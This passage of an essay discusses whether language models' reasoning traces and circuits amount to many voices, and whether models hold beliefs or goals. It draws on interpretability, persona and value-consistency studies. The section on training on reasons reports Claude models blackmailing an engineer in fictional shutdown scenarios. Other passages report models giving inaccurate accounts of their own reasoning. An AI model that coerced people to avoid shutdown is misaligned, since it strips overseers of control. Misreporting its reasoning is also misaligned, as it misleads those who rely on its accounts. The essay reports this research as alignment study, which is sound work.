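In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer, one-tenth on the required format, and none on conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. Conflicts between perspectives and questions with answers also became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

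After 40 steps the model was still working through combinations mechanically. By step 120 its traces contained remarks such as "Again no luck", and it referred to itself as "we". The judge identified two personas, and Kim and colleagues took the "we" as a sign that the personas recognised themselves as a group. But mathematicians writing alone also use "we", and a base model's training text contains a great deal of mathematics.

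Kim and colleagues then compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. They first trained some models on 500 dialogues in which two, three or four characters solved Countdown problems together, and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model prepared with dialogues solved about 38 percent of problems and the one prepared with monologues solved 28 percent, though the monologue model later caught up. For a small Llama model, the figures were 40 and 18 percent at step 150. Preparation with Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on a different task, judging whether political claims were true.

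The dialogues and monologues differ in more than the number of speakers. In the published dialogue, one character notices that 5 × 4 is only 20 when the target is 32, and another offers to recalculate. The published monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. So the dialogues may have taught the models to recover from mistakes. Separating this effect from the effect of multiple speakers would require a third model, prepared with monologues in which one person makes a mistake, notices it and tries again.

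### Whether the judge finds voices or imposes them

Kim and colleagues instructed the judge to look for signs of a new perspective, such as "wait", "but", corrections and moves to another part of the problem, and to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. Suppose someone loading a van mutters, "The wardrobe's 190 centimetres, so it'll fit. Wait, that's without the feet. But the front seat folds down. Now, where does the lamp go?" A judge that followed these instructions could divide this one person's speech among an estimator, a sceptical checker, an optimist and a planner.

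The debates can't rule this out, because every transcript had at least two speakers. The rank correlation shows only that the judge gives higher counts to debates with more people. If it always counted two speakers too many, the correlation would still be perfect. Assigning words to speakers is a harder test, and the figures for it show that the judge can separate different people, but they don't show that it would attribute one person's words to a single speaker. Recordings of people solving problems aloud alone would be a better test, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

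The judge's counts of conversational behaviours agreed well with those of a human rater and another AI system. The forum review *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* takes this as evidence that the study found something real, but says it is less clear what. This seems fair, since raters who share a definition of "conflict of perspectives" can agree on where it applies even if the definition also covers a person correcting their own arithmetic. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) classifies much the same words differently, treating "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction and "alternatively" as a sign that the model is testing hypotheses.

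In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the same model, QwQ-32B, as a monologue-style reasoner and treat its repeated "Wait..." as a sign of wandering attention. They trained it further to write its reasoning as a dialogue between characters. On single problems from a mathematics competition, the new version scored slightly lower than the original, 73.1 percent against 74.4, but with ten problems in one prompt it scored 37.7 percent against 26.7. The extra training alone may explain some of that gain, but the result suggests that explicit dialogue can help in a way that the original model's frequent changes of direction did not.

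The judge therefore found a real difference between the traces, but it probably added some of the voices itself. The reasoning models questioned and corrected themselves more often than the instruction-tuned models did, but calling each correction a new perspective is a choice about how to describe the text. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces show simulated people talking to each other or one simulated mind having such a conversation. They add that the distinction is unclear even for humans if individual minds develop by internalising conversations.

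The models compared are also old by current standards, with the newest dating from May 2025. The steering and training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A newer model might solve the same problems with fewer reversals in its reasoning, or its developers might have trained it to write in a different style.

A model might also have reached the same answer without the argument in its trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed sentences from models' reasoning one at a time to see whether each was necessary. Most of the general-purpose models largely did not need the written steps, but models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended on them much more. In the traces of those reasoning models, a checker's objection can therefore affect the answer, as a note to oneself can, whether or not there is a separate checker.

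### The relay jury

The second claim concerns the calculation behind each token. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by Queloz and Beckmann, compares a language model to a jury that works in relays. A new panel of jurors arrives every morning, reads the notes on a table, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others just count how often a name comes up in the evidence. There is no foreman and nobody sees the whole case, but the jury must deliver a single verdict on the last day.

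Each panel corresponds to a layer of the network, the notes to information in the residual stream, and the verdict to the prediction of the next token. The residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads select information from the stream, and other components process it and write the results back. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a procedure together, often across several layers.

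Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used separate pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was around 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Combining these results gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in school, which was not the method the network had used.

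Other mechanisms duplicate each other's work. GPT-2 Small, an older model, can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" because some attention heads copy the right name into the prediction. If researchers suppress one of these heads, backup heads in later layers compensate. The first mechanism researchers find may therefore be only one of several that could produce the answer.

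Whole circuits can also substitute for one another. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search while discouraging the reuse of connections found earlier. Twenty searches produced several circuits that could each perform the task but had little in common. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could still perform the task without any one of them.

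Mechanisms also sometimes work against each other. In one model, a circuit correctly used a syllogism's form to determine whether it was valid, but other mechanisms responded to whether the premises were plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if it contained an absurd premise such as "All vegetations are institutions."

Queloz and Beckmann call this organisation polyphonic, a word they say echoes Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky. They prefer it to "distributed", which they reserve for tasks shared among separate people and tools, and to "fragmented", which suggests that something was once whole. They describe Dostoevsky's novels as leaving the whole to emerge from the interplay of voices. In Bakhtin's strict sense of polyphony, however, an active author brings those voices together, whereas this organisation has no central coordinator.

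### Understanding without a single home

Queloz and Beckmann reject the conclusion that a jury doesn't understand a case if no single juror grasps all of it. They argue that people still need a concept of understanding to decide when to trust a model. A doctor with an unusual patient can't rely on a model's average score on medical tests, because the model may have got that score from superficial cues. The doctor needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how the disease works.

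By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from "sound circuitry" for the task. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond to the relevant parts of the subject and it uses the relations between them correctly. The case must activate this circuitry in the right way, and the circuitry must control what the model writes. The circuitry can be a coalition of mechanisms that are inadequate on their own, and the coalition can vary from case to case.

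In a medical example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the symptoms in the description activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fitted its second diagnosis. This shows that the model used a diagnosis to reach its answer in this case, but not that it would do so for every patient.

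Other circuits are more general. A Llama model used the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, days and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it added 8 and 6 and later converted 14 into February.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its sound circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably that circuitry controls the output). They illustrate the difference with a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It made impossible turns when researchers forced it to take detours, and an early study concluded that it had not learned the street map. A later analysis recovered an accurate map from the network, but the mechanism that located the taxi on that map failed on unfamiliar routes. A driving test alone would therefore have been misleading.

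Their definition also explains why a crude shortcut doesn't always show a lack of understanding. "Somewhere around 92" is a poor answer to 36 + 59, but it is useful when combined with the last digit. But a correct answer isn't enough to show understanding. One model classified film reviews accurately partly by relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews, and changing the name often reversed its classification.

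An obvious objection is that human minds are divided too. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into fast and slow systems. Different parts of the brain can perform the same function, and a healthy part can sometimes take over from a damaged one. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that treating a person as a single unit works in practice. Someone who can explain long division can usually also do it and spot another person's mistake. These abilities go together less reliably in language models. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, but completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that those words don't rhyme.

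The reply is convincing as advice about trust. It also concedes that people and models both have many mechanisms, and so differ in how well the mechanisms work together rather than in how many they have. How well they work together can improve. Many of the examples come from older models, and a newer one might write a better poem. Queloz and Beckmann don't claim that the difference is permanent. They point out that people also have to work at making their knowledge fit together, for example by explaining Kepler's laws to their children with pen and paper.

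Queloz and Beckmann discuss research by Venhoff and colleagues, who broke down a reasoning model's traces into a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model could already make these moves. When a simple program chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared. If this holds more generally, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to check and backtrack. A "Wait" that Kim and colleagues' judge attributes to a sceptical voice could then simply mark a switch from calculating to checking.

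### A design that keeps several voices

Queloz and Beckmann describe networks that already exist. Shaw (2026), in *Polyphonic Intelligence*, proposes a way to build systems that keep several interpretations of the same evidence. A voice here is a semi-independent process with its own assumptions and predictions. The system tries to keep the following total low:

F = Σₖ πₖFₖ + Σ λᵢⱼC(qᵢ, qⱼ)

Fₖ measures how badly voice k fits the data and its own assumptions, and πₖ is its weight. The second sum adds a penalty C, scaled by λᵢⱼ, for each pair of voices whose conclusions, qᵢ and qⱼ, are incompatible. The weights have upper and lower limits, so no voice can have all the weight or none of it. In the mixture of landlords, tenants and lawyers, by contrast, a single word could reduce a voice's weight almost to zero.

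Shaw's article uses two small demonstrations to show that a system can keep several hypotheses active and still act. In one, four voices continue to support two different explanations of the same data. In the other, several voices jointly control a paddle that tracks a moving ball, and their influence shifts gradually when the ball reverses direction. The article doesn't cite Bakhtin or test a language model, so it doesn't show that today's language models work this way.

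### What Bakhtin would count as a voice

The objection to "deep-seated" has several features of an utterance in Bakhtin's sense. It responds to an earlier suggestion, evaluates it, and invites a reply, such as a better wording. It also expresses the stance that faithfulness to the original matters more than vividness. A perspective in a trace can therefore be a voice in the modest sense of a way of speaking that expresses an outlook.

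The perspective is much less clearly independent. The critic shows no opinions beyond this sentence, and it serves the same goal as the voice that proposed "deep-seated", which is a good rewrite. Neither has a stake in the other being wrong. By contrast, each of the two sisters arguing about their father has a case that survives the other's objections. The trace looks more like *The Double*, in which voices interrupt and correct one another inside a single character.

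A researcher could test how stable the critic's stance is by editing the trace so that the next proposal adds no new idea and fully meets the critic's demand. If the model still continues with "But that adds...", it has probably just acquired a habit of objecting. If it drops the objection and raises it again whenever a later proposal adds something, the critic has at least a consistent standard, though the same writer could be applying that standard throughout.

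The final answer also limits the perspectives' independence. A reasoning model usually gives one answer, which may omit its earlier doubts, whereas judges who lose a vote can publish a dissent. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models acknowledged an influence on their answers in their traces and in the answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so 95.5 percent of the time in its traces and 72.5 percent in its answers, and the gap was much larger for several other models. A user who reads only the answer therefore finds a single voice with fewer reservations than the trace contained.

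The pathway that works out the last digit of 36 + 59 is even further from Bakhtin's idea of a voice, because it carries information but has no attitude towards it. It doesn't disagree with the pathway that produces the rough estimate, since both results can be true. Even mechanisms that push towards opposite answers, as in the syllogisms, need not disagree, just as the biceps and triceps pull an arm in opposite directions without holding opposing views.

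A circuit also doesn't address anyone or anticipate anyone's objections. Training has adjusted the layers to work together, so what a circuit writes to the residual stream suits the later layers that use it. But a key is also cut to suit a lock, and it isn't addressed to the lock. The musical meaning of "polyphony", several lines sounding at once, fits these circuits better than Bakhtin's.

Many voices can therefore appear in a text without many mechanisms in the network, and vice versa. A short program could print a stored quarrel between two characters with a single instruction, while a language model can use several pathways to produce "95" with no sign of disagreement in the text. Kim and colleagues' steering experiment partly connects the two levels, because changing a feature inside the network made the text more argumentative. It doesn't show that different mechanisms produce different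 perspectives. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the circuits behind the critic's lines and find that those lines disappeared while the other perspectives continued as before.

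## Whether many voices rule out a single set of beliefs

Several readers of Bakhtin move from the mixture of voices in a model's output to the conclusion that the model believes nothing. The full argument would go roughly like this:

1. A model's output consists of many people's words.
2. Those words express incompatible outlooks.
3. Nothing in the system adopts one of these outlooks as its own.
4. Unified beliefs need a subject that adopts an outlook as its own.
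5. So a model has no unified beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the two premises about adopting an outlook, without the two about words. If unified beliefs require a subject that adopts an outlook, and nothing in the system adopts one, then the system has no unified beliefs, whether its words came from a million people or one. The mixture of voices matters only as evidence that nothing in the system adopts an outlook.

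The outlooks in training text conflict only on some subjects. Landlords and tenants disagree about whether a rent increase is fair, but they agree that March follows February. A model that learned from both could have many consistent beliefs about ordinary facts even if it had no settled view of rent. The argument applies at most to contested questions, though some of these are important, such as whether it is acceptable to mislead a customer.

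### Borrowed words and present dispositions

A grandmother might speak almost entirely in proverbs. She says that many hands make light work when the family has a field of potatoes to dig up, and that too many cooks spoil the broth when her grandchildren crowd round the stove. She didn't make up either saying, and they conflict as general claims. Yet her family can easily tell that she thinks extra people help with work that divides into separate jobs and get in the way otherwise, even though she has never said so in her own words.

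A person who quotes proverbs shows what she believes by which one she picks for which occasion. Her belief is a disposition to say and do certain things in various circumstances, and it is separate from the question of where she learned the proverbs. The same distinction applies to a language model. Influence functions can estimate which documents a model learned a phrase from, but finding out whether it has a view about helpers requires describing different situations to it, such as work in a kitchen or a field, and seeing what it recommends.

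Bakhtin thought that people's beliefs begin as other people's words. In "Discourse in the Novel" he compared two ways schools teach a text, reciting it by heart and retelling it in one's own words, and he found the same difference in how people take in ideas. Authoritative discourse is speech that people accept because of who is behind it, such as religious dogma or the words of a father or teacher. People must accept or reject it as a whole. They can repeat it but can't rephrase it freely, so it stays separate from the rest of what they say.

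Internally persuasive discourse is speech that people accept because it convinces them, even if no authority supports it. They retell it in their own words, apply it to new situations and combine it with other ideas. A person's outlook forms as several such voices compete for influence, and they may later turn against one that once shaped them.

Suppose a father tells his son never to borrow money. The boy repeats the rule to his friends when he is ten, but at thirty he takes out a mortgage. He still refuses to borrow for a holiday, and explains that his father was right about borrowing for things that can't be resold. The rule came from his father, but the man now uses it to reach conclusions his father never mentioned. If learning from many voices ruled out belief, neither he nor anyone else would have beliefs about debt.

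A defender of the argument can reply that people have something models lack, such as memory, a body or lasting commitments. But people who lose the ability to form new memories still keep the beliefs they already had, so a similar loss would make a model's beliefs hard to revise but would not remove them. A body may explain why people care about being right, as Matusov argued, but it does not seem necessary for believing that March follows February.

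A more serious difference is that the man's commitments last. If he lectures his sister about debt on Monday and borrows for a holiday on Tuesday, she will point it out, and he will have to find a reason or change his mind. This pressure does a lot to make a person's beliefs consistent. A user can put similar pressure on a chatbot within one conversation, but doesn't know what the chatbot told someone else an hour earlier, so consistency across conversations would have to come from training.

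### Training on cases and training on reasons

Bakhtin's distinction suggests a test of whether training has done this. A model that has only learned to recite a principle should follow it only in situations like those in its training. If the principle works more like internally persuasive discourse, the model should also apply it in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments at Anthropic that come close to this test. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a company is about to shut the model down and the model has read emails about an engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to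 15 percent. When the assistant's replies also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

In another set of examples, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave them thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Before training, a Claude model had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should act and why. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19 percent without this rewriting.

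Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it, which is Bakhtin's reciting by heart. They trained experimental models on documents about the constitution. The models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and used blackmail less often. Some of these models had been trained on many more documents than others, so recall and behaviour might have improved separately. Even so, documents and stories that weren't about blackmail reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

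These results count against the premise that nothing in the system adopts an outlook, if adopting one means letting it guide behaviour in new situations. Bakhtin allowed that a word could be both authoritative and internally persuasive, though he thought this was rare. An internally persuasive word has to be accepted through argument, and someone might object that the developers instead chose the outlook and adjusted the model until it prevailed. But children don't choose their parents' words either. The constitution has an authority behind it, and the experiments suggest that its reasons influenced the model more than its verdicts did.

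It is less clear whether the model as a whole or the Claude persona adopted the outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think", and the difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The principles seem to belong partly to the Claude persona, so the trained model can depart from them when it writes a different character.

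Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a model on text about an imaginary chatbot called Pangolin, which answers in German even when the question is in English. When they later labelled the next speaker in a script "Pangolin", the model wrote German. Rethink Priorities argues that the model was predicting what Pangolin would say, as a scriptwriter might, and need not have thought that it was Pangolin. A scriptwriter can write an honest character without being honest. But if the same character handles a company's email every day, the company will care a good deal about what that character is likely to do.

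Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training gave narrow results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Whether a model makes a principle its own therefore seems to depend on how developers teach the principle, and their attempts often fail.

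### Whether stated opinions survive rewording

Researchers have also tested consistency more directly by asking for the same opinion in different ways. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the question's meaning, but every model's answers shifted.

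To judge the size of the shifts, Khan and colleagues compared them with the differences between the average answers of people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' shifts were often larger. But national averages lie fairly close together because averaging removes most of the disagreement among individuals, so a shift can exceed the differences between countries without being large. A better comparison would be with people who answered the same questions with the options in both orders, but Khan and colleagues didn't make one.

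In another test, GPT-4o rewrote each cover letter in two ways to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the pairs. Asking for a reason before the rating had a large effect on ratings of letters that differed in long-term or short-term thinking (0.77 by the study's measure) and almost none on ratings of letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). Telling the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some ratings. Khan and colleagues regarded these roles as interchangeable for this test, although an applicant and a manager might want different things from a letter.

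They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in 11 countries. It seemed to rank the countries when it had to favour one, but answered "no preference" for every pair when it had that option. A person who thinks all lives are equal would also have to pick a country if "no preference" weren't an option, so a forced answer may reflect a habit of choosing rather than a belief.

Newer models seem much less sensitive to rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked three leading models to choose between treatments that favoured different values. Repeating the same question changed the answer 3 percent of the time and paraphrasing it less than 9 percent, a difference that could have been chance. Reversing the values in the description, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed the answer much more often. This control is important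 because a model that always chose treatment A would also give the same answer to every paraphrase.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found no reliable effect of paraphrasing on four models' answers to 262 questions. In one question, a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain, and the model has to choose which to move first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs, though ten pairs are too few to establish much.

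*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked two models each question five times. Their answers were highly consistent on mathematics but conflicted on more than half of the subjective questions. A model could give conflicting answers about this often even if it gave one answer much more often than the others on every question. For example, if each question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 87 percent of the time, all five answers will agree on only about half the questions, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.50.

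The study used a sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's answers more consistent than its underlying probabilities would. This setting raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, which increases the lead of the most likely token. If the whole answer is one token, a probability of 59 percent becomes about 87 percent. On many subjective questions, the models may therefore have given competing answers almost equal probability. The models that chose treatments ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still repeated their choices 97 percent of the time. Consistency evidently varies a great deal with the question and the model.

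### Changing the task

Paraphrasing a question usually doesn't change its genre. A formal question about rent is still formal after someone replaces "increase" with "rise". If a model's opinions come from a mixture of voices, changing the genre should affect them more than paraphrasing does, because the genre determines which voices have the most influence.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested almost exactly this. They gave five models pairs of countries and asked which had cooler people, better vibes, higher life expectancy and so on. The models either answered the question on its own or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The instructions never asked them to pretend to be anyone. With 15 countries, six traits and 20 repetitions for each order of the two countries, the experiment took 126,000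 prompts per model.

Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found that the model's choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these comparisons. Changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing or changing the sampling temperature. Relative to their own averages, all five models were more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script and to richer countries when answering the question on its own. They conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, and that its answer to a bare question is only one of them.

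This is good evidence for the heteroglot reading, but some of the variation needn't involve belief. A travel writer may call Peru more exciting than Switzerland in a video and leave that out of a school essay. It's also hard to hold a firm opinion about which country has "cooler people".

Variation on the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, is harder to excuse, because facts such as Japan's life expectancy don't change with the writing task. Choices about these traits still differed in 31 percent of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model overall, and its choices varied most on which country is more democratic. These changes were probably small, though. With so many repetitions, a statistical test can detect very small changes, and the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places across tasks for the factual traits, compared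 with 1.9 for the subjective ones. In another experiment with 50 possible outcomes, such as harms and benefits to different groups, the broad order of importance also stayed much the same across tasks.

Even a single sentence in the prompt can change a model's answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) placed a statement before each question and tested whether the answer changed. Answers to World Values Survey questions changed most when the statement contradicted the model's usual view. On factual questions, a false statement reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, from 79.4 to 22.4 percent. Accuracy also fell when the statement was the model's own earlier answer.

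Rethink Priorities offers a possible explanation, which is that the model is continuing a script that includes the assistant's own lines, so an odd remark makes further odd remarks more likely. People also feel bound by what they have said, but usually because they think it was true or don't want to look foolish, whereas a model may stay consistent only because scripts tend to. Consistency within a conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a belief in a model than in a person.

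So the premise that nothing in the system adopts an outlook is roughly right for the question of which country has better vibes, but wrong for many clinical choices. This variation makes it hard to give a single answer about "the model". It is also a problem for the argument from many voices, because the model learned from the same training text whether its answers are stable or unstable.

### What a belief requires

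The remaining premise is that a single set of beliefs needs a subject that adopts an outlook as its own. Philosophers disagree about what belief is, and three well-known accounts give different reasons for doubting this premise. Suppose a company's email assistant writes that customers deserve the truth. Does the assistant believe that?

On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to speak and act as its believers do across a wide range of situations. To count as believing that honesty matters, an assistant would have to correct a flattering error in an advertisement, for example, and advise a colleague against hiding a fault. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends such an account, allows for cases between believing and not believing. A lecturer may sincerely argue that all races are equally intelligent and still be surprised whenever a Black student makes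 the cleverest remark. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent, or simply that she doesn't. A model that is honest under the name Claude and less so under another name seems to be a similar case.

According to interpretationism, the view behind Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a belief if attributing that belief lets us predict its behavior efficiently and accurately. If "it thinks customers deserve the truth" predicts the assistant's emails better than any equally simple description, then on this view the assistant has that belief. Given Trhlik and colleagues' results, an interpretationist would have to add conditions such as "when writing news articles", and each condition makes the attribution less useful.

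Representational accounts require more than the right behaviour. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that has a content and plays a certain part in reasoning and action. To find one, researchers would look inside the network for a state that represents an email as misleading, then check whether suppressing it changed what the assistant wrote. Researchers have done something similar with the features for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Queloz and Beckmann warn that competing mechanisms make it harder to attribute beliefs to a model as a whole, because one circuit may represent the email as misleading while others determine the reply. This would make the belief hard to locate or limit its influence, but it wouldn't show that the state was absent.

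None of these accounts requires a separate act of adopting an outlook. People believe that the kitchen floor will hold their weight without ever having considered it. If "adopting" an outlook only means that it guides what a system says and does, the premise is plausible, but experiments have to decide whether models adopt outlooks, and some of the results above suggest that they partly do. If it means consciously endorsing the outlook, most human beliefs would not qualify.

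A critic could insist that belief requires consciousness even when nobody performs such an act. This position is respectable, but it makes the number of voices irrelevant, because a system trained on one author's works that never contradicted itself would be just as incapable of belief.

### Characters that a user and a model create together

If principles can belong to a persona, it matters whether a persona can have beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion users seem to meet in a chat is an illusion. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, and ten exchanges might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Passing on detailed transcripts doesn't turn the doctors into one doctor.

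Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the comparison is misleading because copies of a model are exact duplicates and doctors are not. If the second doctor had all the memories and dispositions of the first, it would be much less absurd to say the same mind had continued. They acknowledge that this reply covers only some cases, because a company may send an easy question to a small model and a hard one to a large model within the same conversation.

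Their main objection is that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They describe a game of *Dungeons and Dragons* in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza, a bard. Roberta is kind, so her personality would be a poor guide to how the Queen will act. Callum can predict the game better by considering what the Queen wants, which is order at court. Both players keep track of what the Queen is like, and Callum's expectations limit what Roberta can plausibly make the Queen do. If Roberta leaves and a language model takes over her role, using the transcript and the character sheet, the Queen can continue as a character in the game.

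Keeling and Street argue that the Queen has beliefs and desires because she is a "real pattern", Dennett's term for a regularity with a description shorter than a list of every detail. Anyone can predict the game from the Queen's wishes, though nobody could do so from the activity of the players' neurons. They say the same of the character in a chat, which the user and model sustain together, using the transcript as a shared record. They leave open whether such a character is conscious.

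One worry is that this gives minds to too many things, such as Frodo Baggins. Keeling and Street are tempted to deny that Frodo has a mind, because the text of *The Lord of the Rings* is finished. If a reader asks what Frodo would do in a situation that Tolkien never described, nothing produces an answer. The Queen can answer back and surprise Callum, and a chatbot's character can do the same with a user. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, can't, because the castaway has to supply all of Wilson's opinions.

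By this standard, Ivan Karamazov no longer has a mind of his own, however well Dostoevsky made him argue. Keeling and Street suggest in a note that a character might qualify while the author is still writing and can imagine new responses. Bakhtin's description of characters who can always answer back would then fit the writing of a novel better than the printed book.

The argument depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street leave others to defend. Even an interpretationist could resist the argument. Perhaps Callum's prediction succeeds because Roberta has beliefs about the Queen, and "the Queen wants order" is short for "Roberta thinks the Queen would want order". Of the two, only Roberta would then have beliefs. Similarly, the beliefs of a chatbot's character might be shorthand for what the trained model has learned about how to write that character. Birch's critics would then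 have found a useful way to talk about the trained model without identifying another mind.

The user also contributes less in some settings. An assistant that answers a company's email overnight has no user like Callum to correct it when it acts out of character, though its instructions and the transcript still constrain it.

If Keeling and Street are right, many voices don't rule out belief, because each character can have beliefs of its own. The watchman in the midnight story believes that it is dark, the assistant believes that the sun is up, and each belief helps predict what that character will say next. These beliefs are unified only within one character in one conversation. A company that wants to know how its assistant will behave next week needs to know whether the next conversation will produce a similar character, and it can't learn that from the transcript of this one.

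### A library, a novel, a committee report and a person who quotes

A library, like a language model, contains many people's words and incompatible outlooks, but it has no beliefs. It can hold both a sermon and an atheist pamphlet because adding one doesn't change the other.

*Little Dorrit* is also full of borrowed phrases, but its contempt for admirers of the financier Mr Merdle is Dickens's own. A reader who wanted to know what Dickens thought of a later financier would have had to ask him. A novel can therefore be good evidence of its author's unified beliefs without holding those beliefs itself.

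A committee's report is a harder case. Suppose Councillor Hobday sits on a committee of three deciding whether the council should run a village bus. All three members agree that it should if and only if the village needs the bus and the council can afford it. They vote as follows.

| Member | Does the village need a bus? | Can the council afford it? | Should the council run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
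| Hobday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adeyemi | Yes | No | No |
| Pike | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that everyone accepts. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the committee just prints the three results, its report expresses neither any member's view nor a view of the committee's own. The committee could instead settle the conflict, perhaps by accepting the first two votes and recommending the bus. The report would then express a position that two of the three members reject, and the committee would have something like a belief that isn't just a count of its members' beliefs.

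A mixture of voices can have the same problem. Suppose a model gives equal weight to the ways Hobday, Adeyemi and Pike talk, and always produces the most probable answer. If it is asked the three questions in separate conversations, it answers yes, yes and no. But if a transcript already contains both yes answers, only Hobday's voice fits, so the model recommends the bus. The model can be consistent within that conversation and still have no consistent view across conversations.

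The grandmother has borrowed as many of her words as the library has, but unlike the library, she tends to adjust one judgement in the light of another. If someone tells her that the potato field is a single short row, she will send most of the family home and say that too many cooks spoil the broth. She will also remember the short row next year. It doesn't matter that she expresses these judgements in proverbs.

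A base model is close to the library. A post-trained assistant is more like the committee, with training as its procedure for settling conflicts. Evidence from clinical choices and from training on reasons suggests that this procedure sometimes works across conversations as well as within them. However, evidence from news articles and video scripts suggests that the genre the model is writing in often determines which view it expresses.

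## Whether many voices rule out goals

A small-town political party might contradict itself in every leaflet and still pursue one goal, such as getting the harbour dredged. It promises fishing families that it will keep out cheap imports and promises restaurants cheaper fish, while its candidates quarrel in public about the library. But over twelve years, its councillors trade their votes on the library for seats on the port committee, support a rival's budget in return for a survey of the seabed, and ask three different ministers for a grant. Anyone who followed the party's votes could work out its goal, but it might not be clear from the leaflets alone.

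The best evidence of a goal is a series of choices that keep serving one end despite obstacles. If the last minister refuses the grant and the party starts looking for a private lender, it probably wants the dredging. If it only had a habit of writing to ministers, it would write to another one.

This is why goals should be treated separately from beliefs. The party can pursue its goal without a settled view of imports. It needs to know facts such as who controls the money and how deep the channel is, but the voices in a model's training text mostly agree on facts like these. A language model with inconsistent opinions about rent could in principle still steer thousands of conversations towards one result.

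### One character out of many

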